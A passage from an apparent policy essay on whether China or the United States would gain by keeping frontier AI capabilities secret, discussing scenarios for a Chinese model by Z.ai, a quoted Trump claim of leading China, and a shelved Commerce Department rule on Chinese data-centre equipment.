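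- The model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours.

Only the last scenario would hide the model's abilities from the United States. Limiting foreign access would make the model harder for Americans to use or study, but if thousands of Chinese companies were using it, American officials would soon hear how good it was. In ChinaTalk's second scenario, the reasons for holding back are fear of cyberattacks and bureaucratic caution, not worry about prompting American laboratories to work harder. Z.ai, the model's developer, suffers because investors doubt it can sell the model abroad.

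China would also be hiding how close it was to the United States, as the Soviet Union did in 1949, rather than hiding a lead. Secrecy might keep American laboratories from speeding up, but Chinese developers have gained customers and influence by giving strong models away, and they would lose some of both if they stopped.

### American boasts

American leaders have openly claimed a lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump said in September 2026, "We are leading China, and all others". Chinese officials who want more money for AI can quote such a boast in their budget requests. The boast doesn't reveal the size of the lead, so the United States could in principle be much further ahead than Beijing suspects. But it gives up the main benefit of secrecy, which is that a rival sees no reason to hurry.

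The Trump administration has sometimes held back to avoid a Chinese reaction. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department drafted a rule restricting the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centres, where it could help spies. The administration shelved the rule in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing, a few months after a confrontation over rare-earth minerals. It apparently feared Chinese trade retaliation rather than faster Chinese research, and it accepted a greater risk of espionage.
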